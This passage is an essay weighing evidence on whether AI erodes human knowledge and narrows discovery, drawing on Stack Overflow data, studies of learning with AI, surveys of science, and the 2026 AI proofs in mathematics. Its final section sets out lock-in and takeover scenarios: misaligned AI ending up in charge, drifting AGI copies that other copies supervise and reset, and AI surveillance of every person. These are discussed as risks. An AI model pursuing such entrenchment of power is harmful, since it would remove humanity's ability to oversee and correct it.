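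More accurate advice still lowers the stock of knowledge in this extension, as Acemoglu and colleagues stress, because they hold the rate of AI discovery fixed while accuracy rises. Kallel and El Louadi let both rise together, and the stock can then grow as AI improves. They cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as proof that AI contributes something. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that AI can produce real novelty where a machine can check the result, as in games and formal proofs, but doubt that it can where checking is slow or costly. Their warning therefore applies better to bedside medicine or teaching than to mathematics.

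### Grandmothers and other people who keep learning

Everyone in the model is alike. Each cohort chooses its effort once, for the same private reward, and then leaves. Hollis Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real populations include older people whose reward comes from passing on what they know. She draws on the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes, who argues that women past childbearing age shaped human evolution by providing for the young. In every population studied, about a third of adult women are past that age and still productive. An AI that gives quick answers doesn't give a retired surgeon a reason to stop training juniors, because she isn't looking for an answer about her own case.

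Robbins notes that people who keep up their effort regardless of AI would enter the equation in the same place as τ_syn, so we can use the model to test her objection. In the example, the community produced about 620 units of general knowledge per period before AI. If one per cent of its members kept up their old effort, they would supply about 6 units, the stock of general knowledge would settle at 2.9, and 73 per cent of decisions would succeed, even with the AI that caused a collapse before. The example favours Robbins's objection because the community began with far more effort than it needed. A field that depended on a few hundred active researchers would have less to spare.

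She also objects that the model leaves out differences in what people want, which weakens the case for a total collapse even more. When the stock X is very small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the effort each person makes is proportional to X raised to half their elasticity. As X shrinks, the effort of someone with an elasticity of 10 falls as X⁵, much faster than X², while that of someone with an elasticity of 2 falls only in proportion to X. So a small minority with low elasticity, because they are curious or bound by professional rules, would stop the stock from reaching zero, though it could still settle at a very low level.

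Given these objections, the argument for a total collapse of shared knowledge fails, but the argument for a decline might hold. The supply of experienced practitioners also depends on novices. Today's senior engineers became good judges of code by writing a great deal of it, and Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2025 model by Ide in which automating entry-level work interrupts the transfer of unwritten skills. Robbins proposes paid posts for experienced practitioners to audit AI systems over many years, which would reward expertise but wouldn't by themselves train new experts.

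Kallel and El Louadi add that nobody has measured the elasticity on which the result depends, and that it probably differs a great deal between professions. They also note that Socrates, in Plato's *Phaedrus*, feared that writing would make people forgetful, and that people later had similar fears about printing and the internet. They don't consider this history decisive, because earlier tools mostly stored and transmitted thoughts, whereas an AI agent can also do the reasoning.

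Another weakness is the assumption that personal advice is useless to people without general knowledge. A patient can take the right antibiotic without knowing what bacteria are. The assumption is more realistic for a doctor who has to judge a recommendation than for a person who simply follows one, and many people may come to follow AI advice this way.

### Fewer questions in public

The usual evidence for this effect comes from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions in public. A 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs found that activity there fell by about 25 per cent within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, compared with similar sites that ChatGPT affected less. By July 2026 the site received only 1,442 questions a month, 99 per cent below its 2014 peak, according to PPC Land (2026). ChatGPT cannot explain all of that fall, because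 the number of questions peaked long before generative AI arrived, as Poleg shows in *Questions Humans Still Ask*.

At first, Stack Overflow lost mainly the questions that taught other people least. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) classified 54,600 questions and found that the share of basic ones fell from about 33 per cent before ChatGPT's release to 6.7 per cent three years after it. According to the studies summarised in *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026), newer users account for most of the decline, while experienced contributors tended to stay. Sharma and Li, whose work Knowledge at Wharton describes, found a 3.9 per cent rise in questions that combined topics in a new way, or about 1,672 more a month. But their data end in 2023, and by July 2026 the whole site was receiving fewer questions than that each month.

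Its smaller sister site for developers using Ethereum, a blockchain platform, shows why the cause is hard to isolate. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports that questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, and that the typical wait for a first answer rose from 3.35 to 12.83 hours. But the most experienced users were already leaving before capable chatbots existed, and their share of accepted answers fell from 53.5 per cent in 2020 to 10.9 per cent in 2022.

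The effect may be absent on Reddit, where people ask about everything from plumbing to tax. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) estimates that posts asking for information did not decline, and its margin of error rules out a fall of more than 3.4 per cent. An earlier study reported a fall of 8.3 per cent in Reddit's advice communities. The newer study's main comparison ended before the summer of 2023, when chatbots were much weaker than they are now, so it is weak evidence about the present.

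Wikipedia seems to have suffered a milder loss. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lyu and others, which found that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia about subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the encyclopedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by about 8 per cent in a year. Wikipedia recruits its editors from its readers, so losing readers could mean fewer new editors, even though it removes no existing knowledge.

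Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers' reasoning about hard problems may have moved to private chats or company documents, where researchers can't count it. They propose tracking several public sites together and obtaining data from private ones. They would also check whether the quality of AI advice has declined in fields where public discussion has thinned. Programming shows no sign of such a decline, since coding agents have become much better while Stack Overflow emptied. This counts against their version of the theory, in which AI depends on the public stock of knowledge, but not against the original model, in which the advice stays accurate and only people's ability to use it declines.

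### Learning with and without AI

In a controlled experiment reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on practice problems than pupils without AI, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam that everyone sat unaided. Another group used a tutor version that gave hints written with teachers and withheld the answer. Compared with pupils without AI, this group did 127 per cent better in practice and about as well in the exam.

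A well-designed AI tutor can help students learn more. In a 2025 experiment at Harvard, Kestin and colleagues had 194 physics students learn one topic from a specially designed AI tutor at home and another in a well-taught class. The students learned about twice as much from the tutor, and in less time. They took the test straight after each lesson, so the experiment doesn't show how much they remembered months later.

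Adults at work show a similar split. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library they had never used. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they scored 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without one. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations as well as code scored higher than those who had it do the whole task.

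These results fit the model's distinction between finished answers, which replace effort, and explanations or hints, which supply general knowledge and make effort more worthwhile. The harm therefore depends partly on how the AI is designed. A school can insist on the tutor version, but a firm with a deadline or a pupil at home with a free chatbot has less reason to do so.

Professional standards may offer less protection than Kallel and El Louadi expect. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Doctors working without AI found at least one growth of the main precancerous kind in 28.4 per cent of examinations before their centres introduced it, and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so changes in patients or workload could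 explain part of the fall.

The most widely quoted study is weaker than any of these. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. Those who used ChatGPT showed weaker connectivity between brain regions, and most could not quote from the essay they had just written. When they later wrote without it, they did worse than people who had never used it. But only 18 people returned for that last session, and the task was narrow. Kallel and El Louadi also note that neuroscientists dispute whether lower connectivity means poorer thinking. And people who let a machine write an essay will remember less of it, whether or not any lasting ability has changed.

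The model depends on how much less people choose to learn over years as advice improves, and none of these experiments measures that.

### The end of decomp.dev

A community of hobbyists lost a shared website in October 2026 because AI had made their work easy. They practised matching decompilation, which means writing source code that a computer translates into exactly the same machine code as an old video game. A moderately large game used to take several volunteers years. The website, decomp.dev, tracked each project's progress. On 15 October its administrator, Luke Street, announced that it was closing. He wrote that recent AI models had made the work much faster, but "the community aspect of decompilation has been broken" (Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*).

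Street's complaints are mostly about how people treated one another. Some people copied unfinished projects and completed them with AI, against the wishes of the volunteers who had started them. Some rushed out barely working versions of a game while volunteers were still decompiling it. Street had designed the site as a kind of game, in which a rising percentage was the reward for slow work. The percentage stopped being a reward once anyone could raise it by paying for more computing.

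The word "closing" also overstates what happened. According to Tom's Hardware's *Game decompilation hub freezes leaderboard*, existing projects will keep their pages and continue to report progress, but no new projects may join. Decompilation continues, and it is faster than before. Street acknowledges in GamesRadar+'s *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken* that the attention also attracted newcomers who sincerely wanted to learn.

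This mechanism differs from the one in the model. The programmer with a bug stops learning because she already has the repair she wanted. The volunteers at decomp.dev wanted the work itself, the companionship and the credit. AI reduced those rewards while increasing the supply of finished code, so the public stock, as defined in the model, may even have grown.

Whether it did depends on what the code was for. Street says the aim was mainly research, to understand how the games worked and what their makers had left behind. Without guidance, AI models can produce code that matches the original machine code perfectly but doesn't read like what the original developers would have written. A project can therefore now match 100 per cent of the code without anyone having understood the game.

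## Whether AI narrows or widens scientific discovery

Science is a good place to look for an effect of AI on discovery, because scientists publish their findings and other researchers can count them. Such studies need to measure three things separately: how much scientists discover, how wide a range of questions they study, and how new their ideas are.

A hypothetical institute has ten entomologists. Each studies a different insect and publishes two papers a year, so the institute produces 20 papers a year on ten insects. Then someone releases a million labelled photographs of honeybees and an AI that can analyse them. Six entomologists switch to honeybees, joining the colleague who already studied them, and AI helps all ten write four papers a year. Output has doubled to 40 papers, but the institute now studies four insects instead of ten. Neither figure measures how new the ideas are. The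 28 honeybee papers might include an unexpected discovery about how bees navigate, or they might only measure wings a little more precisely.

Suppose instead that nobody switches, and the institute hires five honeybee specialists who each use AI to write four papers. Output again doubles to 40, and more than half the papers are about honeybees, but every other insect still has its researcher. A measure based on each topic's share of papers would fall in both cases, although the institute dropped topics only in the first.

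### Evidence from published papers

The largest study of the question is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* later accepted in revised form. It covers 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The team trained a language model to detect the use of AI from a paper's title and abstract, and it flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75 per cent.

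Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and led their first project 1.37 years sooner. To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues converted each paper into an embedding of 768 numbers, drew random batches of papers, and calculated the diameter of the space that each batch covered. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63 per cent less than batches of other papers. The gap appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70 per cent of some two hundred sub-fields. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22 per cent less than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that many researchers work on similar topics without engaging much with one another's work.

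These figures compare AI papers with other papers, so they don't show that science as a whole now covers less ground. The second version of the institute would produce the same pattern. AI was used in fewer than one paper in a hundred, so a 5 per cent difference in range could hardly have changed the total. Hao and colleagues accept that the comparison also can't establish that AI caused the difference. The most common methods included support vector machines and convolutional neural networks, which sort data into categories or find patterns in images. The AI was mostly not the kind that people now argue about, and the results for language models are preliminary.

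The team found that the clustering of AI papers had almost nothing to do with a topic's popularity, earlier impact or funding priority, but was related to the amount of available data. A small example shows how good data can make a search worse. Four laboratories are looking for a gene to target with a drug. Of five candidate genes, one leads to a drug worth 100, one to a drug worth 30, and three to nothing. Without data, each gene is worth 26 on average, so the laboratories have no reason to choose the same one. If each picks a different gene, there is an 80 per cent chance that one of them finds the best drug. If a public database reveals which gene is worth 30, the other four are worth 25 on average, so every laboratory that goes by the averages picks the known gene and nobody finds the best drug. If the database reveals a worthless gene instead, the other four are worth 32.5 on average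 and the laboratories keep searching among them.

In online experiments, Johannes Hoelzemann and colleagues found that accurate data about a fairly good option narrowed people's search and made them less likely to discover the best one. They called this a streetlight effect, after the story of a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because he can see there.

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett made a broader argument in 2024, warning of a "monoculture of knowing" in which questions and methods that suit AI crowd out the rest. A psychologist who uses a language model to simulate volunteers can try a thousand questionnaires in an afternoon, but can't learn from the model how a particular child plays. Part of the danger they describe is that scientists might believe they were exploring every hypothesis when they were exploring only those that AI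 can test. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) examined a related worry by having AI agents carry out empirical studies from start to finish. It found that the agents used diverse methods and got consistent results, and that their weakness was in interpreting those results.

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) checked whether papers overall have grown more alike since 2022, as they should have if language models were already narrowing science. They compared the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025, scoring the distance between two papers as 0 if both use the same words equally often and 1 if they share no words. In mathematics and physics the average distance stayed flat. In computer science it fell almost in a straight line, but the fall began years before ChatGPT, as the field concentrated on deep learning,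 and if anything it has slowed a little since 2021.

Papers in the health and life sciences at first appeared to confirm the fear, because they had been growing more similar, and did so faster after 2022. But most of the increase disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 standard phrases about licences, data sharing and who had contributed what. The study ends in 2025, so it doesn't cover the much stronger systems of 2026, but it weakens the claim that narrowing was already well under way.

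*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI scored higher on measures of novelty, including new combinations of existing knowledge, and received more citations in both the short and long term. The size of these gains depended on how researchers used AI. These findings are compatible with Hao and colleagues' results, since many researchers can each do novel work on the same subject.

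### Research ideas written by AI

People still chose the topics in those studies, but in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) had AI choose them. They gave five research agents sets of five related papers, let most of the agents search for more, and asked for a new research question and a method. The agents, run on five different language models, produced 219,655 usable ideas in 155 areas of research, from cryo-electron microscopy to offshore wind.

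The AI ideas in each area were more alike than the human papers in that area. The average distance between two AI ideas was 0.554, 7.5 per cent less than the 0.599 between two human papers. AI ideas were also closer to the five papers they started from (0.322) than later human papers that cited at least one of those five were (0.410). The AI ideas covered 28.5 per cent of the keywords that would be most common in the field a year later, compared with 36.5 per cent for the human papers.

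The comparison of distances puts the AI agents at a disadvantage because they were given five papers and asked to build on them, whereas a person may cite a paper in passing while working on something else. The comparison of variety is fairer. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the only large commercial model in the test, produced a narrower range of ideas than any of the four smaller models, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily produce more varied ideas.

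Instructing an agent to be original helped move its ideas away from its starting papers but did not make them more varied. Agent Laboratory, which was told to propose things "unlike anything seen before", ended up almost as far from its starting papers as people did, but its ideas were the least varied of the five agents'. It seems to have moved away from those papers in much the same direction each time.

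*Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) found that the human ideas outside AI models' range were not simply of lower quality. AI's narrower range of ideas therefore matters more than it would if AI left out only bad ideas. The same blind spots recurred in 66 models, and working with a person didn't remove them.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises models by the economist Joshua Gans that give a theoretical reason to expect a different result from stronger AI. In these models, AI fills the gaps between things already known. Suppose metallurgists have tested alloys with 10 and 20 per cent nickel, and a modest AI can estimate the properties of everything in between. Work close to existing results becomes easier, so scientists do more of it. If a better AI can bridge the gap between 10 and 60 per cent, it becomes worthwhile to test the distant alloy and let the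 AI estimate the alloys in between. In Gans's models, only AI above some level of ability pushes scientists towards novel research, but this also spreads knowledge more thinly and can slow growth.

### Whether science was already becoming less novel

A long dispute about whether science was losing its novelty began before language models were in wide use. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become much less disruptive since the middle of the twentieth century. They used an index that asks whether later work cites a paper in place of its predecessors or along with them:

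D = (A − B) / (A + B + C)

A is the number of later papers that cite the paper but nothing on its reference list, B is the number that cite both the paper and something on its list, and C is the number that cite something on its list but not the paper. If A is 6, B is 2 and C is 2, the paper scores 0.4. A paper that made everything before it obsolete would score 1, and one that only consolidated earlier work would score −1.

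Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, objected that reference lists have grown longer. The more works a paper cites, the more later papers will happen to cite one of them, which raises C. If C in the example rose from 2 to 32 and nothing else changed, the score would drop from 0.4 to 0.1, although the paper was no less original. They conclude that the index can't be used to compare periods.

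Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found another fault in the disruptiveness score. If a paper has no references, later papers can't cite them, so it gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anybody cites it. Databases list many papers without references, especially old ones, but most of these did have references that the databases failed to record. As record-keeping improved, these false high scores became rarer and the average fell. Without them, the decline disappeared for papers and shrank for patents.

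A reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), repeated the analysis with the critics' data, index and exclusions and still found a substantial decline. It also notes that the critics' data contained three times as many works without references as the original data, including the *Captain Underpants* children's books. According to the reply, nearly 100 studies have reported a decline, some using measures that don't rely on citations.

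The reply deals better with missing references than with longer reference lists, since many citation studies could share the bias that longer lists introduce. Some decline in disruptiveness is likely, but its size is uncertain. Park and colleagues also found that the number of highly disruptive works had stayed roughly constant while the total grew, so these works became a smaller share of research without becoming much rarer in number. In any case, chatbots can't have caused a trend that goes back to 1945.

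### Mathematics in 2026

The evidence that AI widens discovery comes mainly from mathematics, where within a few months AI went from solving an occasional open problem to solving them in bulk. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 63 per cent of the problems were solved outright and another 27 per cent in special cases, with results in most broad areas of mathematics. A typical result took about three hours of computing, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers.

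Counting solved problems can overstate the ability of an AI that picks easy ones. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) therefore starts from a list of the open problems that mathematicians' papers mention most often. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to December 2026, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's results over the previous decade. The October release had a similar share, with 78 counterexamples among its 372 problems. These figures count against another suspicion, that AI mainly finds counterexamples. Refuting the claim that every number of some kind has a certain property takes only one number that lacks it, which a machine might find by searching, without any general idea.

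Theoretical computer science has had a similar year. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. Either formula has over two quintillion terms when written out for a grid of 20 rows. A shortcut makes the determinant easy to compute, but in the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has none.

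The new proofs show that he was right. Anthropic's version proves that computing the permanent of an n-by-n grid using only addition and multiplication takes at least about 2^((log n)^(4/3)) steps, up to a constant in the exponent. This eventually outgrows every fixed power of n. *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two computer scientists, calls it the most important result in its field so far this year.

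A faster way to find a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of cables that connects every town on a map, appeared on the same day as those proofs. The new method takes time proportional to the size of the map and uses no random choices. Earlier methods either needed random choices or were slightly slower, and the problem had been open for decades. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, who published the method, write that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's 6.2 Astra. Their own work was checking the argument and then simplifying it, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

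A solved problem adds to the amount of discovery but may not contain a new idea. Some AI solutions apply human techniques in unexpected places. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes how OpenAI's model used one of his favourite tricks, replacing one kind of geometric space with another from a different branch of mathematics, in two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart. He called the solutions deeply creative. Other solutions seem to contain something with no human precedent. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the answers to hard problems, rests on a newly invented code. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards that proof for most of her career, described the code to her husband as "some alien craziness".

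The proofs of VP ≠ VNP are a mixed case. An established research programme had spent years attacking the problem with advanced algebra and geometry, but neither company's proof uses that approach. Both compress the calculation, which is a difficult step, and then finish with diagonalisation, which Aaronson calls the oldest trick in the book. The proofs are new more in how they reach the result than in the techniques they use, but the same is true of much celebrated human mathematics.

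Mathematics was also the one subject out of twelve in which Tang and Yang found AI's ideas at least as varied as people's, even with the weaker models they tested.

### Laboratory sciences

Nothing comparable has happened in biology or chemistry, although AI has made real contributions there. AlphaFold's predictions can stand in for measurements that would once have taken a laboratory months or years. In 2020 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a neural network on about 2,500 molecules, used it to search a library of drug compounds, and found halicin, an antibiotic structurally unlike the usual ones. In 2025 a trial with 71 patients gave encouraging results for a lung fibrosis drug for which AI had chosen the target and designed the molecule.

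Materials science shows how easily discoveries can be overcounted when checking is slow. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them stable. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri then examined a sample and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. The same year, researchers at Berkeley reported that their automated laboratory had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the measurements and argued that none of the materials were new, because the system had misclassified slightly disordered versions of known compounds.

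Mathematicians can avoid most of this delay by using Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. An AI system can try thousands of arguments and keep those that pass, while a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. If a research project takes one year of thinking and nine of testing, an AI that made the thinking instantaneous would shorten it from ten years to nine. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* makes the same point about physics, where only an experiment can decide between equally consistent theories. Robots and better simulations may speed up testing, but they can't shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years.

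When experiments are slow and expensive, researchers are tempted to run the ones whose results they can already guess from existing data, which again concentrates research where data is plentiful. So the fields where AI adds least to the amount of discovery may also be those where it narrows the range most.

### Who chooses the questions

People had already posed and cared about every problem on djbinder's list. The same is true of the October release, for which OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 known problems. The results therefore show that AI can answer a wide range of questions, but they are not evidence that it poses a wide range of questions itself.

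Stating a question well takes skill. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how the mathematician Thomas Bloom collected Paul Erdős's problems, which were often stated ambiguously, and worked out the most sensible version of each. If a problem is stated wrongly, a machine can give a correct answer to a question nobody meant to ask. Left to Solve, a website where volunteers set their AI agents to work on open problems, reported 2,616 solutions within days of its launch in November. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* explains that some were valid proofs of statements that had been mistranslated into Lean, and many others concerned entries in an encyclopedia of number sequences.

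Companies currently decide which questions get the most computing power, and their reasons aren't purely scientific. OpenAI says it put its best model to work on the Millennium Prize problems, which carry million-dollar rewards, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes such results as a form of marketing. A famous old problem makes a better announcement than an obscure new one, so famous problems have an advantage, much as Hao and colleagues found that problems with plenty of data do.

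In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Soon afterwards, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a letter of protest that more than 8,000 colleagues have signed. They argue that companies that use open problems to test their models risk closing lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or questions, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).

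Events have partly answered them on techniques. In May OpenAI published a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. Within a week, human researchers had adapted its method to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

The worry that AI will leave mathematicians with fewer new questions is harder to dismiss. They tend to find new conjectures while they are stuck on old ones. They try a special case, notice a pattern they can't explain, and write it down for others. If AI supplies the answer in three hours, most of that exploration never happens. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) reports that some mathematicians have also stopped ending their papers with open conjectures, for fear that bots will collect them. AI could in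 principle pose new questions too. Tang and Yang's experiment is the closest thing to a test of that, and it found that the machines' questions were less varied than people's and stayed close to what the machines had been given to read.

The number of people asking questions may fall as well. In an October MIT survey of 268 early-career mathematicians, about 70 per cent thought their chances of staying in the field had fallen since July and 9 per cent thought they had risen, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey*. They answered within weeks of a shock, and may not actually leave. But mathematicians had already lost something that later proofs cannot restore. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) reports that Tasmin Chu, who studies percolation, or how fluids spread through random networks, said she grieved less for the answer than for the years of quiet thought she had expected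 to spend on it.

### Whether people understand the answers

A day after the October release, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI. It cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and she had to ask a model to assemble the main claims from fragments throughout the text. The code of some video games that AI has decompiled is similarly hard for people to read.

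Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis looked even worse at first, because it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean with no ordinary explanation. Within five days, a team at Anthropic had used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo then set out the central argument in 15 steps, which connect the prime numbers to elliptic curves, a family of equations that had seemed to belong to a separate part of mathematics. By the end of the month, another group had announced an extension of the method to a wider class of functions, according to the Czech report *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* on Root.cz.

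So mathematicians came to understand the proof after it was found, and AI did much of the explaining. But the Riemann hypothesis is an unusually favourable case, because half the profession wanted to know how the proof worked. Few people will spend a month studying the 300th paper in a bulk release. If machines produce results faster than people care to read them, a growing part of mathematics will be proved and usable by other machines, but unknown to any human. Whether that would be a loss in itself depends on the value of discovery.

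### What is left of the second premise

The amount of discovery in mathematics and theoretical computer science has risen faster than at any time on record, and some of the ideas are new, so the simple claim that AI makes discovery shrink is now false in those fields. In the laboratory sciences, the evidence points to moderate gains and a tendency for AI work to concentrate where data is plentiful. That tendency is small in the published record and hasn't measurably narrowed science as a whole.

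A version of the premise about human inquiry has better support. Mathematicians could stop proving theorems while the journals fill with machine proofs, as in the earlier example. It would then matter a great deal who, or what, decided which theorems to prove, because even if a machine answered every question it was given, whoever chose the questions would still determine the range of inquiry.

All this evidence also comes from systems that people had directed to do research. The second premise concerns a world in which AI already aims at pleasure or a stand-in for it, and the proofs of 2026 are weaker evidence about that world. They show that such a system could keep making discoveries at very little cost, but they can't show that anyone would ask it to. A company that earns more from companionship than from theorems could have the same system spend all its time talking to users.

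## What could make such a state permanent

A comfortable world without discovery would be much less worrying if it lasted only fifty years. The third premise is that it becomes permanent. History seems to count against this, because governments, religions and moral codes have all kept changing. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman reply that past orders ended for reasons that AGI could remove. (Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.)

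### Why past orders ended

Foreign powers ended many past regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded. Outsiders can also unsettle a regime just by living differently. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Communist Party members in the Soviet Union lost faith in their system because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. A government that ruled the whole world would face neither problem. No such government has existed, but that is weak evidence about the future, because one has been technically possible for only a short time.

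A ruler's death can also bring change, because a new leader may have different views. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. AI systems don't age, and an assassin who destroyed one copy would leave the others running.

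Many coups and revolutions succeeded because soldiers or police joined them or stood aside. A government that used loyal AI systems as its soldiers, police and power-station staff would not depend on anyone who could defect.

New technology has often changed people's values. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Japan gave up guns almost completely while it was isolated, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. But Finnveden and colleagues doubt that any invention would let a weak group overthrow an already dominant power with as many loyal AI systems as it needed.

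### How AI could preserve a set of aims

A world government might be founded on the rule that the state must keep everybody comfortable and content. Its founders would have to record what the rule means, but a written constitution can't cover every case. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of gene editing, for example. An AGI could spend years discussing hard cases with the founders, such as whether to allow a painful operation that prevents greater discomfort later. It could then answer on their behalf after they die.

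AI systems would also have to carry out the rule. That depends on *alignment*, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, and nobody can yet do this reliably. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in needs only an easier version, because AI of roughly human ability would be enough and a government without competitors could use slow, wasteful ways of checking it. Founders might also accept small errors in the copied values if the alternative was to trust many generations of successors. If alignment fails altogether, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to end up in charge, not a return to the ordinary human world.

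Even a loyal system might change as it learned about the world. When a hard case arose, the government could therefore start up an unused copy of the original AGI, explain the facts and ask for a ruling. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. The government could give several copies the facts in different orders, to check that the order hadn't determined the answer. Less experienced copies could supervise those that had worked for years and reset any that had drifted.

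The stored copies also need protection, which redundancy provides with little effort. Suppose each copy independently has a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed in any year, and the government replaces lost copies at the end of each year from any that survive. With *n* copies, the chance of losing them all in a given year is 0.01ⁿ.

| Copies | Chance of losing all in one year | Chance of losing all within a million years |
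|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically certain |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 63% |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.01% |
| 10 | 1 in 100 billion billion | 1 in 100 trillion |

Multiplying the chances like this is valid only if losing one copy doesn't make losing another more likely. That is roughly true of fires and earthquakes if the copies are far apart, but not of a worldwide disaster. Toby Ord puts the risk of a natural existential catastrophe at about 1 in 10,000 this century, or one in a million a year. At that rate, if every such disaster destroyed every copy, the chance of losing them all within a million years would be 63 per cent even with a thousand copies.

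Finnveden and colleagues argue that an AI-run civilisation would survive disasters that might kill everyone today. Biological pandemics wouldn't affect its machines. Asteroids and supervolcanoes do most of their worldwide damage by throwing up dust that blocks sunlight for years, and a civilisation with nuclear power or enough stored energy could wait for the dust to clear.

Errors in judgment are harder to make independent than errors in storage. Suppose five copies of the AGI each misjudge one case in a hundred. If their errors were independent, a majority would be wrong in only about one case in 100,000. But copies of one system share its flaws, so an argument that misleads one could mislead all five.

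The government would also have to stop anyone from overthrowing it. In the extreme case, it could assign an AI system to watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues quote a 2022 price of about $10 an hour for computing power comparable to a human brain, or nearly $90,000 a year for each person watched. If the price fell tenfold every decade, which is within the historical range they give, the yearly cost would be under $900 after twenty years. They consider this far more surveillance than a dominant government would need. It might only have to prevent people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or settling space outside its control.

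An order maintained by AI would have little reason to censor most ideas, since it wouldn't depend on the people who held them. It could last without most of the controls that Mond places on science in *Brave New World*.

### Long-lived rulers, designed citizens and distant stars

MacAskill describes several other ways power or values could persist. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, or train an AI to imitate him closely, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine that ended ageing would let a ruler stay in power without either technology.

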